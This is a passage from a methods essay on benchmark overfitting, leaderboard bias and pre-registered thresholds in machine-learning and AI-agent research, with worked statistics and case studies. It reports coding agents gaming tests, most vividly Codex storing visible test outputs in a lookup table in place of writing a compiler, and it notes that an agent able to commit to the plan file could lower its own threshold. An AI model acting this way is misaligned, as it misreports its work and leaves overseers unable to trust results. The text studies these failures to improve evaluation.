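LMArena also argues, correctly, that the bias disappears as new users vote, but the speed depends on what happens to the old votes. If the site combines 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 3,000 fresh ones, an 11-point bias shrinks to 5.5 points. Discarding the old votes removes it immediately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the policy of April 2026, which still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. The site labels the score of a released variant preliminary until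 that variant has enough fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would prohibit withdrawals and cap the number of variants tested at once, perhaps at three.

When Meta launched Llama 4, the version on Arena's leaderboard was customized to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025). Its score therefore didn't measure the publicly available version, however many votes it received, and Arena arranged to test that version separately.

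Developers can also train on the kind of prompts that Arena users write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena counters that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can become much better at one leaderboard's questions without improving much elsewhere.

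### What automated searches do

An agent can try more ideas in a night than most Kaggle competitors try in a month. The preprint *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the choices made in such a search hold up on new data. The agent, running on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to improve predictions of ten material properties, such as stiffness. It made 701 attempts in seven separate searches. Each search could change only one part of the work: the hand-designed input features, the predictive model, the numerical encoding of the materials, or the training data.

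During a search, the agent saw each attempt's average score over five splits of the training data (the inner score). The team then froze the best code from each search and scored it once on an outer holdout, whose labels the agent could not read. For every property, a winner had already been chosen from the frozen versions and the unchanged baseline using the inner scores.

Nine of the ten winners were also best on the holdout, compared with about 2.3 expected by chance. Excluding one tie, 89.3% of pairs of finalists ranked in the same order inside and outside the search. This is good evidence that the search usually chose the right finalist, though there were only four or five finalists per property and some were far apart. It is weaker evidence that the inner scores measured the size of each gain correctly.

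Across six of the properties, one encoding reduced error by 1.4% during the search but increased it by 3.0% on the holdout. The increase came mainly from the two smallest datasets.

The search made its only wrong choice on exfoliation energy, the energy needed to peel a thin layer from a crystal. New features cut the average error from 42.85 to 38.79 on the inner splits, but on the holdout the baseline's error was slightly lower, at 25.53 against 26.11. The holdout had only 128 cases, and the baseline's error was much lower there than on the inner splits, which suggests that a few difficult materials dominate the average. The baseline may have won on the holdout by luck, even if the new features are better.

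The gaps are much larger in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about coding agents. *SpecBench* sets 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test requires both in one query.

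Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower with each of three search methods, including Karpathy's autoresearch rule of keeping the best version so far. The worst gaps grew with task size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

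In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler but instead ran the visible test programs through an existing one and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the lookup table scored higher. The lookup table would have met a registered success threshold of 95% on the visible tests.

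Zhao and colleagues call the whole SpecBench gap "reward hacking", which is misleading for most cases. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote pieces that worked separately but failed together, and the hidden tests were harder by design. A large gap can therefore appear even if the agent writes only one version. A gap on a randomly split Kaggle test needs another explanation, such as selection among versions or noise.

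More searching did not reliably reduce the gap, and for Codex and Claude Code the typical gap grew in the later steps. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the compiler task by 25 points. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, and newer models have since overtaken the study's GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures may overstate the problem today. However, none of the tested models eliminated the gap.

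### A fixed bar on a broken test

Hidden tests are of little use if they check the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems based on real issues in open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI vetted the set fairly carefully, having three experts review each problem before publishing it in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

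That leaves at most 418 problems, or 83.6% of the benchmark, without a known flaw. If a developer had registered 90% as its success threshold, a model would have to pass at least 32 problems that the auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Having seen the answers would make this much easier. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement did not, along with the software version that introduced it.

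OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

The audit concentrated on problems that a model tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject good solutions but not tests that accept bad ones. A later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, found both. The pass rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review identified 200, and a separate review by software engineers identified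 249. The problem the engineers found most often, in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, was tests that checked too little and so could pass an incomplete fix.

A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105. Some of those fixes may have been good, but the score doesn't show which. A developer could have registered a threshold of 80% before the run and met it without cheating, but still not known whether the model could do the work. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

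### When overfitting is small or large

The smaller the test set, the more a leaderboard's top score tends to exaggerate the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 models are all 80% accurate and make independent mistakes. On 10,000 examples, the top score will be about one percentage point too high. On 400 examples it will be about five points too high, and on 128 about nine. GEPA was an extreme case, because it used 16 validation items to choose its instructions. The exaggeration is smaller when the models are similar, so a leaderboard of closely related image classifiers is more reliable than its number of entries suggests.

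Overfitting also depends on what the searcher can see and do. Kaggle competitors got a score for predictions on examples whose answers they didn't have. SpecBench's agents could run the visible tests, write any program and keep whichever version scored best, which made a lookup table possible. Overfitting is likely to be small when the test set is large, a random split separates it from the holdout, and the search receives only a score. It can be very large when the searcher can inspect the tests, or when those tests cover only part of the claim. Publishing the test items adds another risk, because later models may train on them.

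The reassuring studies are mostly about rankings, which are more stable than absolute scores when the test data changes. But a threshold is usually an absolute number. A prediction that the best ImageNet model would score at least 80% on new images would have been wrong by almost eight points, largely because the new images were harder. A prediction that it would beat AlexNet, a 2012 network, by at least 20 points would have been correct, since the gap was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

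## Choosing the threshold

The rule in the training example was based on the absolute score of a single run with the new learning-rate schedule. A more reliable rule would compare the average score of several runs with the new schedule to the average of several runs with the old one. To set thresholds on that difference, the researcher has to estimate the noise and decide on the claim, the metric, the comparison, the smallest effect that would matter, the number of runs and the action that follows each outcome.

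### The claim, the metric and the comparison

The claim is the sentence the researcher hopes to publish, and it should be no broader than the test. In the training example, the claim might be that the new schedule raises average accuracy across seeds for this model and dataset, with the same training budget. Supporting that takes more than one good run, and even ten good runs on one dataset wouldn't support a claim about image classifiers in general.

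The metric has to measure what the claim is about. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a language model on maths problems that followed two incompatible answer conventions. In the main dataset, the second convention simply added one to every answer. The model scored 21.8% under the second convention when the training data mixed the two, and 44.5% when all the second-convention problems came last. A threshold on that score would suggest a large gain in ability, but the order of the data only changed which convention the model used. Its total score under the two conventions barely moved, from 52.8% to 51.3%.

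A fair comparison gives the baseline and the new recipe the same number of fresh seeds, the same computing budget and the same amount of tuning. Rerunning the baseline costs more than reusing its 80.0% average from earlier runs, but it is safer because a software update or a different type of chip may have shifted the score since then.

### The smallest effect that would matter

Suppose the new schedule adds a setting that engineers must tune for every model, and the team wouldn't accept the extra work for a gain of less than half a point. Half a point is then the smallest effect of interest, even though the agent claims a full point, because the team would still accept a gain of 0.7.

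Practical consequences are the best basis for choosing a threshold. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" when their score on a 100-millimetre scale improves by about 9 millimetres. A treatment that reliably improves the average score by 2 millimetres has a real effect, but few patients would notice it.

When nobody can name the consequences, researchers use conventions. The "small telescopes" rule for replications sets the threshold at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* uses it in a replication of a brain-stimulation study. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) applies it to a finding that people exposed to organic food judged others more harshly. The original study had 21 people per group, which put the threshold at 0.384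 points on a seven-point scale. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 points and could reject effects as large as 0.384. The rule's weakness is that a smaller original study produces a larger threshold, which is easier to rule out.

Lakens also suggests that, without theoretical or practical guidance, researchers could use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This makes the study's limits clear, but a team that can afford only three seeds would then treat only large gains as important.

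Whatever the basis for the threshold, the researcher has to fix it before seeing the results. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in one of them. This result was inconclusive under the declared bound of 0.20 standard deviations, but would have counted as negligible under a bound of 0.25.

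### The noise and the number of runs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation across seeds, $n$ the number of seeds for each recipe, and $\hat{d}$ the observed difference between the two averages. The standard error of that difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 0.18 \text{ points}$$

with 10 seeds per recipe. Writing $\delta$ for the smallest effect of interest, here 0.5 points, the researcher registers two rules:

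$$\text{support if } \hat{d} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > 0, \qquad \text{refutation if } \hat{d} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta.$$

The left-hand sides are the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on the true gain. With 10 seeds, an observed gain above 0.29 points supports the claim, a gain below 0.21 refutes it, and anything in between is inconclusive. These rules will wrongly support the claim 5% of the time if the schedule does nothing, and wrongly refute it 5% of the time if the schedule adds exactly half a point.

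Power is the chance that a rule fires when it should. If the true gain is $\delta$, the support rule fires with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\text{SE}} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. By symmetry, the refutation rule has the same chance of firing when the true gain is zero.

| Seeds per recipe | Standard error | Support above | Refutation below | Power of each rule |
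|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 99% |

With three seeds, about half the tests would be inconclusive, whether the schedule is useless or adds half a point. These figures hold only if the noise is known. If the researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, the power falls to about 85% with 10 seeds and 35% with three. Halving the smallest effect of interest quadruples the number of runs needed.

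A larger test set doesn't remove the need for repeated runs, because it reduces the luck of which examples are in the test but not the differences between models trained with different seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured the spread in accuracy among 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their pretraining seed. It was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. On the third task, it would take 636 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good methods are within a point of each other.

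A pilot, which is a small set of runs made before the main test, can supply the noise estimate, but that estimate is noisy too. Knopov and Shvai tried this with a public collection of 1,000 copies of one image network, using five pilot runs per method to choose a sample size that should have given 80% power. In one setting the real power was only 66%, partly because small pilots often miss the occasional very bad seed. When they based the sample size on a cautious upper estimate of the noise, the power rose to 80% and the average number of runs rose from 34 to 50.

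### When both rules fire

With 10 seeds, no result can satisfy both the support rule and the refutation rule. With 14 or more, the support threshold is below the refutation threshold, so results between them satisfy both. With 20 seeds, for example, an observed gain of 0.25 points counts as both support and refutation.

The two findings are compatible because the schedule improves accuracy, but by less than half a point. Lakens lists this combination as one of four possible outcomes when a study tests both for a difference and for its absence. The registration should label this outcome, for example as "real but too small to matter", and specify the action to take, which in the training example would be keeping the old recipe. Otherwise, the researcher could decide after seeing the result whether to report it as a success or a failure.

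### Why failing to reach significance is not refutation

Suppose 10 seeds per recipe give a gain of 0.25 points. The one-sided p-value is about 0.08, so the gain isn't significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.54, which includes both zero and the half-point gain that the team wants. Concluding from this result that the schedule has no effect would be what Mayo and Spanos (2006) call the fallacy of acceptance. The mistake is common. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

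Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities with two one-sided tests. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and the researcher can treat the methods as equivalent for practical purposes. The method comes from drug research, where manufacturers use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

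The refutation rule in the training example is the upper half of an equivalence test. Lakens calls this half a test for inferiority. It is enough here because the team will reject a harmful schedule as readily as a useless one. Showing that two methods are interchangeable requires both halves.

Knopov and Shvai show how a test of such a claim can fail when there are too few runs. An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training a type of image model, with two runs of each. The score was the probability that the model ranks an unfamiliar kind of image as stranger than a familiar one. The two averages differed by less than 0.006, and Knopov treated differences under 0.01 as unimportant because the new method was more complicated to use. But the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test could not show equivalence. In a simulation with the same noise, two runs per method gave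 only about a 3% chance of showing it. An 80% chance would need 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were the one observed.

### Severity

Power describes a test before it runs, whereas the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how strongly a result supports a particular claim afterwards. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) argues that data are evidence for a hypothesis H only to the extent that H has passed a test that "probably would have found evidence that H is false" if it is false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. Popper required that some result be able to refute the claim. Mayo also requires that such a result be likely if the claim is wrong, which makes the requirement a matter of degree.

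Severity can be calculated for claims about the size of an effect, as *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* explains. Suppose that 10 seeds per recipe give a gain of 0.40 points, which is above the success threshold. To assess the claim that the true gain exceeds some amount $g$, suppose that it equals $g$ and work out how often the test would then give a less favourable result than 0.40:

$$\text{severity} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.40 - g}{0.18}\right).$$

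The claim that the schedule helps at all ($g = 0$) has a severity of 99%. The severity falls to 80% for a gain of more than a quarter of a point, and to 29% for more than half a point. The result is therefore strong evidence of an improvement but poor evidence of one as large as the team wanted. To claim a gain of at least half a point, the team needs a lower bound above 0.5, which requires an observed gain of about 0.8.

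*Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) stresses that severity belongs to a claim, not to a test in itself, and that searching the data for a pattern lowers it. If an agent ran the 10-seed test on 100 useless schedules, each against its own fresh baseline runs, the chance that at least one would pass would be over 99%. A report that the best one passed would have almost no severity, even though each test was sound.

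### What each outcome permits

Last, the researcher chooses what to conclude and do after each possible result. For the training example with 10 seeds per recipe, the registered plan might contain this table.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid run, such as unequal training budgets | None | Fix the fault and repeat the whole test with fresh seeds |
| Gain above 0.29 | The schedule improves accuracy; report the interval | Adopt the schedule |
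| Gain below 0.21 | Any improvement is smaller than half a point | Keep the old recipe |
| Gain from 0.21 to 0.29 | The test did not settle the question | Keep the old recipe, or register a new test with more seeds |

The first row is there because a faulty run can look like a negative result. The preprint *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) makes this check a formal step. It tested whether two language models would write more similar programs from a theory if they received it as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. Each of its two stages had 13 validity checks, which came before any judgement about whether the results supported the hypothesis. If a check failed, the plan allowed no scientific conclusion.

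One check failed in the second stage. Three runs timed out while software was verifying timestamp files, and Panossian repeated them, although the plan allowed only one attempt. Panossian reported the stage as valid, arguing that the failed check concerned the number of attempts, not the data. That is plausible, and the result was negative anyway, so the exception didn't help a favoured hypothesis pass. But the fixed order was supposed to remove this kind of discretion. A plan should state which faults allow a repeat and which apparent faults are really results. For instance, if the new schedule makes training collapse on some seeds, those seeds belong in the average.

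Panossian's plan also set the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome. If a valid run missed any criterion, Panossian had to report that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" and then list every failed criterion. This is stricter than the decision matrix in the Kubernetes preprint, which fixes the conclusion but not its wording.

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026), another single-author preprint, combines fixed wording with a failure branch for each stage, which specifies what happens if that stage misses its threshold. Xun studied a small language model that held information about cause and effect internally but didn't use it in its answers. Xun planned to find where the model held this information, then alter the activity there so that the answers would reflect it. A detector would trigger the intervention.

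The full system missed its main threshold. A measure of how far misleading correlations still influenced the answers had to fall to 0.08 but stayed at 0.38. Xun first concluded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. The logs then showed that the detector had not fired in any of the 2,400 cases that needed it, so the intervention hadn't taken place. Xun had registered the number of detector firings only as a diagnostic. If it had been registered as a validity check, the run would have counted as an invalid test of the intervention.

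Xun then registered a second test without the detector, with three main outcomes and a consequence for each. The measure fell only to 0.26, an outcome that barred the next planned experiment. The conclusion registered for that outcome was that this family of interventions was "bounded as a whole" at that location, which is too strong for a test of two doses in one small model. Writing a conclusion in advance prevents the author from fitting it to the result, but it doesn't prevent overclaiming.

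### Bad thresholds

A precise, dated threshold can still be useless, most simply because it is too easy to pass. Karpathy's keep rule accepts any improvement, so a useless change has about an even chance of beating a baseline run. An author may also set an easy threshold on purpose.

A threshold can also be too strict. Panossian required all 108 evaluations of the criteria to pass, and only 19 did. Even if the hypothesis had been true and each evaluation had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 108 would have passed only about a third of the time. The evaluations weren't independent, so this is a rough guide, but a long list of compulsory criteria can make failure uninformative.

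Noise can undermine a threshold that depends on an unstable quantity, even with plenty of runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint on predicting when a model will acquire a new ability during training, twice used rules based on half of the maximum value. An outlier can move such a threshold by changing the maximum, and the preprint switched to absolute criteria. One of its registered measures was also a poor proxy, because it rewarded signals that rose and fell with the ability even if they gave no advance warning, which the forecast was meant to provide.

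Sometimes a threshold applies to almost none of the data. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a preprint on removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, made a prediction about low-confidence decisions, defined as those with a confidence of 0.45 or less. At most 0.2% of decisions qualified in any condition. The preprint reported the prediction as not confirmed and labelled a new cut-off of 0.60 as exploratory. With that cut-off, the effect in one model was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Checking the confidence scores in a pilot would have revealed the problem before registration.

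Chen's study registered a threshold that its own earlier result would have failed. In the first model, the order of the training data had seemed to matter little unless all the problems with one convention came first. To test whether this held for a second model, Chen registered a limit on how much the results could vary across the other orders, set at two standard errors of the difference between two averages. The second model's results varied by 2.85 and failed. The first model's results, which the test was meant to reproduce, had varied by 2.18 and would have failed too. Chen had that figure before the run but admits not checking it.

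The limit was also smaller than the differences the experiment could reliably detect. Chen calculated that, with three seeds per order, a difference between two orders had to be at least 3.72 standard errors for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Chen kept the verdict of failure and added a different analysis, labeled as coming after the result, in which the two models looked alike.

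Testing the rule on known cases before the main run can catch many of these mistakes. In the training example, the researcher could first compare the baseline with itself, using fresh seeds. The next comparison would be between the baseline and a version with a well-established advantage of about a point. With 10 seeds per recipe, the rule should refute the claimed improvement about 87% of the time in the first comparison and support it almost every time in the second.

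Chen's first dataset failed a check like this. The order of the data should have mattered when the two halves used conflicting conventions and made no difference when they agreed, but the opposite happened. The model had barely learned the second convention, so Chen rebuilt the dataset and trained for longer. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a preprint on AI code review, tested its scoring program on 12 pre-registered control cases before reading the main result. The program correctly rejected all 12, with no false rejections. With only 12 cases, a program that misses one in five would still get them all right about 7% of the time. The preprint's main effect disappeared after statistical correction, but the successful controls make it harder to blame the scorer for that.

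### Whether fixed thresholds discourage exploration

Many discoveries begin with something nobody predicted, and a researcher who must name the important result in advance may stop looking for others. Writing a plan for each experiment may seem wasteful in machine learning, where an experiment can take five minutes.

The usual reply is that a threshold restricts only what researchers may claim, so they remain free to try anything. An agent can test any number of schedules on the validation set, as long as its report labels the results exploratory and a fresh test decides whether the best schedule works. Chen's later analysis, for example, could reasonably be registered as the criterion for a third model. Labeling it exploratory only means that the second model can't be called a confirmed success.

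Labelling a claim is enough only if the label stays with it. Many of the agents' reports on the simulated employment trial opened without a concrete caution, so the label has to appear beside the claim wherever the claim is made, including in the abstract and any summary that another agent will read.

The objection is stronger when a threshold also decides whether research continues. Xun's rule prevented the next experiment, and if the threshold had been badly chosen, as Chen's was, it could have ended a promising line of work by mistake. It makes sense to use a more lenient rule for continuing research than for claiming a result. In the training example, the team might drop a schedule only if the upper bound on its gain is below 0.5 points, and let the agent keep working on schedules with inconclusive results.

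## Fixing the threshold before the results exist

With 10 seeds per recipe, the new learning-rate schedule must gain more than 0.29 points to count as an improvement. A researcher who has just seen a gain of 0.27 has a strong reason to misremember the threshold as 0.25, or to decide it should have been 0.25 all along. Writing the threshold down helps only if other people can tell that it was written before the results existed and that nobody has changed it since.

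### Registries, hashes and commits

The simplest method is to give the plan to somebody else. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted record the date they received a plan and keep the original. The researcher can add a correction but can't overwrite earlier versions.

A researcher who needs to keep a file private can publish its hash instead. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a single-author preprint on why language models invent references, Naboulsi (2026) registered the plan on OSF before collecting the models' answers and published a hash of the 900 test questions. Most of the questions remain private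 so that future models don't train on them, but a reviewer who asks for them can check that they are the originals.

A hash contains no reliable date, so the date has to come from wherever the researcher publishes the hash. Many software researchers rely on Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier computed from its files, its date and the identifier of the commit before it. Changing an old plan therefore changes the identifier of every later commit. But the date comes from the researcher's computer, and the researcher can set it to anything. The researcher can also rebuild the history around a revised plan, and nobody will notice unless someone else has a copy of the original.

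Publishing each commit immediately largely solves this, because the hosting site and other users then hold copies. Otterson (2026) did so for the plan of the second experiment in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, another single-author preprint, and points out that this is a public record, not third-party registration. Naboulsi's frozen code is harder to check because it is in a private repository that outsiders have to ask to access, and the public copy starts with a fresh history. The OSF registration does at least give the plan an independent date.

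Even a commit with a reliable date doesn't prove that the author hadn't already run the experiment, or that this was the author's only plan. Someone who commits ten plans to separate private repositories, each plan with a 5% chance of a false success, has a 40% chance of getting at least one false success to publish.

### A harness that checks the plan

Otterson's harness, the software that runs the experiment, would not start unless the plan file matched the latest committed version byte for byte. In the experiment, a language model writes tests for a piece of software, and a program inserts small deliberate defects to see which ones the tests catch. A second model, the critic, then writes tests for the defects that the first model's tests missed. Otterson predicted that the critic would catch more of them if it came from a different company than the first model. The plan counted this hypothesis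 as supported only if the p-value was below 0.05 and the difference favoured the other company's critic.

Because the harness compares the file with the latest commit, a researcher can still change the threshold by committing a new plan and starting again. The change then appears in the project's history, where a reader can see which runs followed it. In a search loop, the agent must not have permission to commit to that file. Otherwise it could lower the threshold, commit the change and pass the check.

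The second experiment's harness also enforced rules for accidents, so nobody had to decide after seeing a score whether to repeat a run. It never repeated a valid run, and it repeated a crashed run only once. For each repetition, it allowed the first model at most three attempts at a starting set of tests, and accepted or rejected each attempt without regard to how many defects the tests caught. The experiment needed two of the rules. In one repetition, an unreliable test gave a different result when the harness measured it again, so the harness discarded the whole repetition and drew a replacement. In another, a run crashed and the harness repeated it.

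A frozen plan can't protect against a faulty instrument, as Otterson's first experiment shows. The outside critic appeared to catch 217 defects that the in-house critic missed, and to miss none that the in-house critic caught. The p-value was $9.5 \times 10^{-66}$, and the result met every registered criterion.

But the harness had been cutting off replies from the in-house critic, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at 16,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The outside critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote much shorter replies and had no such limit. The harness rejected the truncated replies and gave them no credit. After Otterson corrected the fault and repeated the affected runs, 32 of the 217 defects were no longer in dispute. The other 185 dropped out of the comparison because the rerun on that program kept failing. The corrected advantage was five defects against none, with a p-value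 of 0.0625, so the hypothesis failed. That is the smallest p-value possible with only five defects in dispute ($2 \times 0.5^5$), so the corrected test could not have supported the hypothesis.

No automatic check had caught the truncation. It was found during a sceptical review of the finished analysis, which examined why those particular rounds were failing. Otterson notes that publishing the false result would have broken no rule. The review is also a useful example because the result it examined was favourable. Researchers who look for faults only after disappointing results can select what they report while following a frozen plan exactly.

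### Recording deviations

Most plans change once the experiment starts. Otterson recorded ten numbered amendments and Naboulsi recorded fourteen. A useful entry in a deviations log gives the date, the change, the reason and, above all, what the author already knew about the results. Naboulsi's log has a column for this last item, and four of its entries show how much that knowledge can vary.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Naboulsi knew at the time |
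|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Replace 45 court opinions that were too recent for the test | No model had answered any questions |
| 15 June | Add a rule for a negative difference between two prompts | A pilot on another model pointed to a negative difference; no main results existed |
| 11 August | Recheck references that the software had accepted as real | A hand check had found 8 fakes among 20; the main analysis had not run |
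| 6 September | Disclose that the study used 12 of its 23 registered models, and add three | The hypothesis most affected had already failed |

The June amendment nearly made the plan worthless. Naboulsi suspected that training rewards models for answers that look well supported, and so encourages them to invent references. One test compared how often models invented references when asked for citations and when asked only for a longer answer. The original plan specified what to conclude if the fabrication rate was at least 5 percentage points higher with the citation prompt, or if the two rates differed by less than 5 points. It had no rule for a rate at least 5 points lower with the citation prompt, which the pilot suggested might happen.

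The first draft of the amendment filled the gap with a rule that the thesis could not fail. A large positive difference would confirm that asking for citations was the cause, a small difference would leave the thesis open until more data arrived, and a large negative difference would be evidence of a broader form of reward hacking. Two rounds of adversarial review rejected the draft. In the final version, a difference of −5 or lower counted as a loss for the claim, and a small difference meant that the claim was not supported. Hashing and dating the first draft would have preserved its rule without making the thesis falsifiable.

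The final version also fixed the formula for the difference. The pilot data gave −2.0 points by one reasonable calculation and −7.0 by another, which fall on opposite sides of the new threshold. In the main study, the difference was +28.4 points, so the amended rule was never triggered.

The August amendment was easier to defend because the plan had set its trigger in advance. Naboulsi had to record an amendment if more than 8% of the references the software accepted were wrong. Naboulsi also reported every main result with and without the correction. Without it, the difference between the two prompts shrinks to +12.6 points, which still supports the claim.

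The September entry is the most worrying, because a log contains only the deviations that someone notices. Naboulsi had cut the number of models for lack of compute but never recorded the cut as a deviation, and noticed the omission only after the main analysis. That analysis had already tested a hypothesis about which questions would tempt models most, with 73% statistical power instead of the registered 97.5%. Naboulsi then added three more models from the registered list under a rule that did not depend on the estimated effect. This raised the power to 83%, and the hypothesis failed again. A harness that compared the collected models with the registered list would have caught the omission before anyone saw a result.

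### Running the experiment in private first

In a drug trial, the results don't exist until patients enrol and months or years pass, so a registration dated before the first enrolment is good evidence that nobody had seen the outcome. But a software researcher can run an experiment in an afternoon, look at the result, and register a threshold that it clears before starting the official run.

Suppose a researcher privately tests useless learning-rate schedules until one gains more than 0.29 points, then registers that schedule and runs the official test with the same seeds. The scores will almost match the private ones, so the useless schedule will pass. If somebody else chooses new seeds after the registration, the schedule will pass only about 5% of the time. The researcher could also commit to taking the seeds from a future public lottery draw. A stronger test would add data that the researcher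 has never seen.

### Committing before the next model exists

Studies that use a language model to label or measure something can be tested on a model that has not yet been released. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the deciding test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company that makes that model can try the method on it before registering.

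The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The registration also has to include the exact prompts and settings, and a plan for what happens if a company discontinues a family or launches a new one.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Since the reviews predate widely available language models, the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero, and the team counted a result of 3% or more as a successful hack. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time, and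 the team counted a result of 53% or more as a hack. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies.

Combinations that hacked one model usually failed on the next, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% each time. The team also followed its own protocol by registering the experiment in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before and was missing from the registration's list of pilot models. Using the last model on the list instead would have given five failures out of five, so the omission hardly matters, but both samples are tiny.

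Interpreting the 73% figures requires a baseline. Across all models, the published results contain 184 valid diary tests, of which 44, or 24%, count as hacks. If success on one model had no bearing on the next, about 76% of the hacks would fail to carry over, which is close to the 73% observed. The next model therefore gave something like an independent test, as the protocol intends, but waiting for it did not make up for a lenient threshold. An independent test still produced a false finding about a quarter of the time, because a threshold of 53% is so close to 50%. With 100 diary pairs, a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%.

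In the review task, only 12% of all valid tests counted as hacks, but 26% of the successful hacks worked again on the next model. A prompt that pushes many models in the same direction can still work when a new model arrives, and a determined researcher could look for one. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who deliberately chose the most promising combination, at least 60% of the hacks still failed.

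The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The wait for the next model is also short. Its median was about ten days from August 2025 to May 2026. Using a newer model without committing to a method would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one combination.

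The method suits claims that should hold for any competent model, but it is no use for claims about one particular model, such as whether it is safe to release. If an effect fails to appear in the next model, it may still have been real but specific to the old one. Thomas and colleagues tested only two tasks, each with two possible answers. Someone could register many methods and report only the one that worked, although AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF eventually makes every registration public.

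### A form for experiments on AI agents

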